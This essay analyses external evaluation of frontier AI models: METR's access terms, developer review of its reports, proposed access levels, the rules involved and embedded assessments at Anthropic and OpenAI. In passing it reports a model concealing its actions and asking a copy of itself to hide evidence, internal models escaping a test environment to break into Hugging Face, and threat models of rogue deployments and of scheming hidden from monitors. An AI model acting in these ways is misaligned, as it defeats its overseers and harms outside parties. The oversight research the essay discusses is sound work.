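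METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol concealed what it had done. In one incident, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR took OpenAI's reporting as a sign that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies, but catching clumsy misconduct doesn't show that OpenAI would catch a model that hides its behavior well. METR acknowledged this, saying that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have become safer or might have learned to evade the monitoring. It wrote that the difference is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because doing so takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

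### Who approves the findings

METR did the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol evaluations under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both reports before publication. METR defended the arrangement in nearly the same words each time. It argued that developers share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and that it is reasonable for them to check a report for trade secrets. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for that check. It said that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, and that it could freely publish anything based only on information that was now public.

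OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluations as "robust formal oversight". The right to block matters more as testing depends more on what the developer shares. If METR had based an alarming conclusion on OpenAI's confidential answers, OpenAI could have kept it out of the report, and the public might never have known. Nothing suggests that this happened. The terms were better than in 2023, when METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

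Under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic in September 2026, METR wrote the first draft of each summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. METR could therefore refuse wording it disagreed with, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

### Claude Opus 5.5

The Anthropic tests also relied heavily on the developer's own evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, and what it knew of earlier models. METR supplemented this evidence with its own tests, which it ran over ten business days with the model's reasoning visible.

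Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, and METR (2026) also tested it through ten business days of access. The five tasks included a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a set of problems in conceptual argument. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not assess the model's alignment or Anthropic's compliance with its own policies.

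Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concluded that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and the company described external testing as consistent with this.

Six weeks later METR published the results of a much deeper investigation at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its main finding as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with most of the acceleration probably due to AI. The earlier and later conclusions can both be true, because other causes could account for the rest of the doubling. But METR reached the later one using internal data on Anthropic's training runs and unreleased models, which it could not have obtained by testing a single model for ten days.

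## Rules on testers' access and assessments inside AI companies

In all of these tests, METR worked with whatever access the developer offered. There was no agreed way to judge whether seven days with GPT-4.5, or ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, was enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common scale that covers what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

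### A scale for access

With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and lets testers fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access gives testers access to all of the model's internal calculations, though the weights can stay on the developer's servers.

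Deeper access helps most with rare behavior. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure). A black-box tester who asks 100 times will miss it with probability

$$(1-0.001)^{100}\approx 0.90.$$

A grey-box tester can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. The tester can use them to calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear, but still has to think of that answer first.

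Charnock and colleagues combined the parts into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, control over safety filters | Instructions and tools the model runs with, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
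| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings | How the developer ran its internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | All internal calculations, unrestricted fine-tuning methods | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The GPT-4.5 evaluation fell short of AL1. METR apparently had black-box access, since OpenAI mentions no fine-tuning or access to the model's internals in the system card. OpenAI also doesn't say there whether METR could use a version without refusal training or turn off safety filters. METR's access exceeded AL1 in one respect, because it saw some test results and AL1 requires only statements about them. The card doesn't cover what METR learned about training data or safeguards. The clearest gap was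 time, as METR had seven days, at most about a third of the 20 business days AL1 requires. OpenAI broke no standard, because neither these levels nor the final EU rules behind them existed in February 2025.

More information might not have helped METR much in a week. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers on a short schedule can't review much extra material. They also suggest deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time, because log-probabilities give precise results from fewer runs. That seems right for question-and-answer tests. But on METR's long tasks, the testers mainly lacked time to study failures and repair the scaffold, and log-probabilities would have helped little with either.

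### Arguments over wider access

The main argument for more access is that testers would miss fewer dangerous abilities. More access can also correct results that make a model look more dangerous than it is. Governments and customers would have more reason to trust the results, since a developer can't as easily pick its best runs when outsiders know how it ran the tests.

The evidence for white-box testing comes from models with public weights, where researchers have used it to find harmful behavior that prompting missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model such as GPT-4.5, so its value there is a reasonable guess.

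Developers worry about leaks and misuse. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest tester could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Testers who work with several companies may also carry know-how from one to another. These concerns have some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

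Most of the proposed safeguards are common in other industries: temporary accounts, activity logs, non-disclosure agreements and secure rooms for reading documents. Testers can also do some grey-box and white-box work through an interface, without receiving the weights. A developer can save staff time by appointing one person to coordinate the test and by using standard terms instead of negotiating each time.

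The release schedule is a harder problem, because a developer may still be changing the model during the twenty business days, or about a month, of testing. A longer test can therefore make the checkpoint problem worse, unless the developer stops changing the model or gives testers time to repeat key tests on the final version.

Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies could provide AL2 now. This is plausible for model access, because companies have sometimes let outsiders fine-tune models or see log-probabilities. It is less obvious for testing time, because Charnock and colleagues found that testers often still got days rather than weeks.

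### What the rules require

| Rule or standard | Force | Who examines | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign | Independent outside evaluators | "Appropriate" access and enough time |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | Outside evaluators | Minimum conditions for a credible test |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Third-party auditor | Yearly audit of compliance |
| US framework of June 2026 | Voluntary on paper | US government | Access up to 30 days before release |

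Companies can choose to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as one way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Under the Code, access can count as appropriate if it follows accepted best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They add that following best practice is not always enough to comply.

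In some passages they describe the Code as treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and in another as requiring that long. The weaker description is safer to rely on, and it leaves a developer room to argue that its case is an exception. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for half of those 20 days, and in 2025 the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. These short tests don't prove a breach, but they show how far practice has been from the guidance.

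AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that METR contributed to, calls for giving testers enough technical access to assess the property they are testing, so a tester who makes a narrow claim needs less access than one who makes a broad claim. The forum also recommends fine-tuning access whenever users will be able to fine-tune the model.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with that section of the law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes these terms. An auditor might do much of this work from documents, so the audit requirement does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will test an unreleased model.

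In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

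The framework applies to government testers and gives METR no rights. Government institutes already had some access, as OpenAI and Anthropic have let the British and American ones examine several versions of their safety filters, along with design details and known weaknesses. A private tester still needs a developer to choose it, even where the EU Code or the Illinois law requires the developer to choose someone.

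### The Frontier Risk Report

A year after its January 2025 essay on the limits of testing before release, METR tried assessing companies instead of individual model releases. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were growing.

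METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop it. METR expected the potential robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

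The GPT-4.5 evaluation could not have supported a conclusion like this. Opportunity depends on a company's monitoring and security, and a tester learns little about either by running tasks on a model for a week.

The companies could not veto the public report, whereas OpenAI had to approve METR's reports on single models. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could include. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving that information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

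METR disclosed that it let companies redact or anonymize details in the report, and that it mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It said it also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices probably helped keep four competitors in the project, but they also make the report better evidence about the industry than about any one company.

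### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues describe two in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unidentified weaknesses.

The other followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They gave much of the work of analyzing about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 worth of model access. Working on site did not by itself give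 the investigators employee-like access, since they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Both promises were voluntary. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

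Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's access had begun. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Anthropic had already chosen the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its independence will need closer scrutiny than that of a nonprofit that refuses payment. Anthropic aims to propose by December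 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

### The September 2026 proposals

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to cover, at a minimum, how a company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. The assessments would run continuously, because monitoring and internal tools change too often for findings from occasional visits to stay accurate.

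METR had only one checkpoint of GPT-4.5, so it could not track how the model's alignment changed during training. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Signs of scheming can also grow during training and then become hidden as the model learns to express its reasoning innocuously. A tester with one late checkpoint would see only the end of this process.

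These assessments carry more risk for developers than ordinary testing does. Evaluators in the office may overhear things outside their remit. They may also find something embarrassing, and a court could order them to hand over their records, as one did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. While participation is voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing to let evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues accept that some of this exposure is unavoidable, since the assessments are meant to find problems. To limit leaks, they suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners.

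There are also few qualified evaluators. An organization that sends staff to work inside a developer may have to take them off pre-deployment evaluations.

### What evaluators may publish

Under the September proposals, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and, in the most serious cases, to a government body.

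Anthropic's October terms come fairly close. The company cannot veto METR's findings, and it can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand. But Anthropic decides whether something belongs in a category, so it would have the final say in a dispute over redacting an awkward finding.

METR published other work on Anthropic that autumn under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

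According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks.

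METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can check little of the assessment themselves. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

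Such redactions are a serious loss if *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) is right. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Other scientists could then form their own view of the risk and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Companies could also learn from each other's methods, which is what Anthropic's redactions were meant to limit. Some of the conflict between transparency and confidentiality would therefore remain even if every company acted in good faith.

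Even with the redactions, METR could disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But after reading the private version of the report and extensive internal data, it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.
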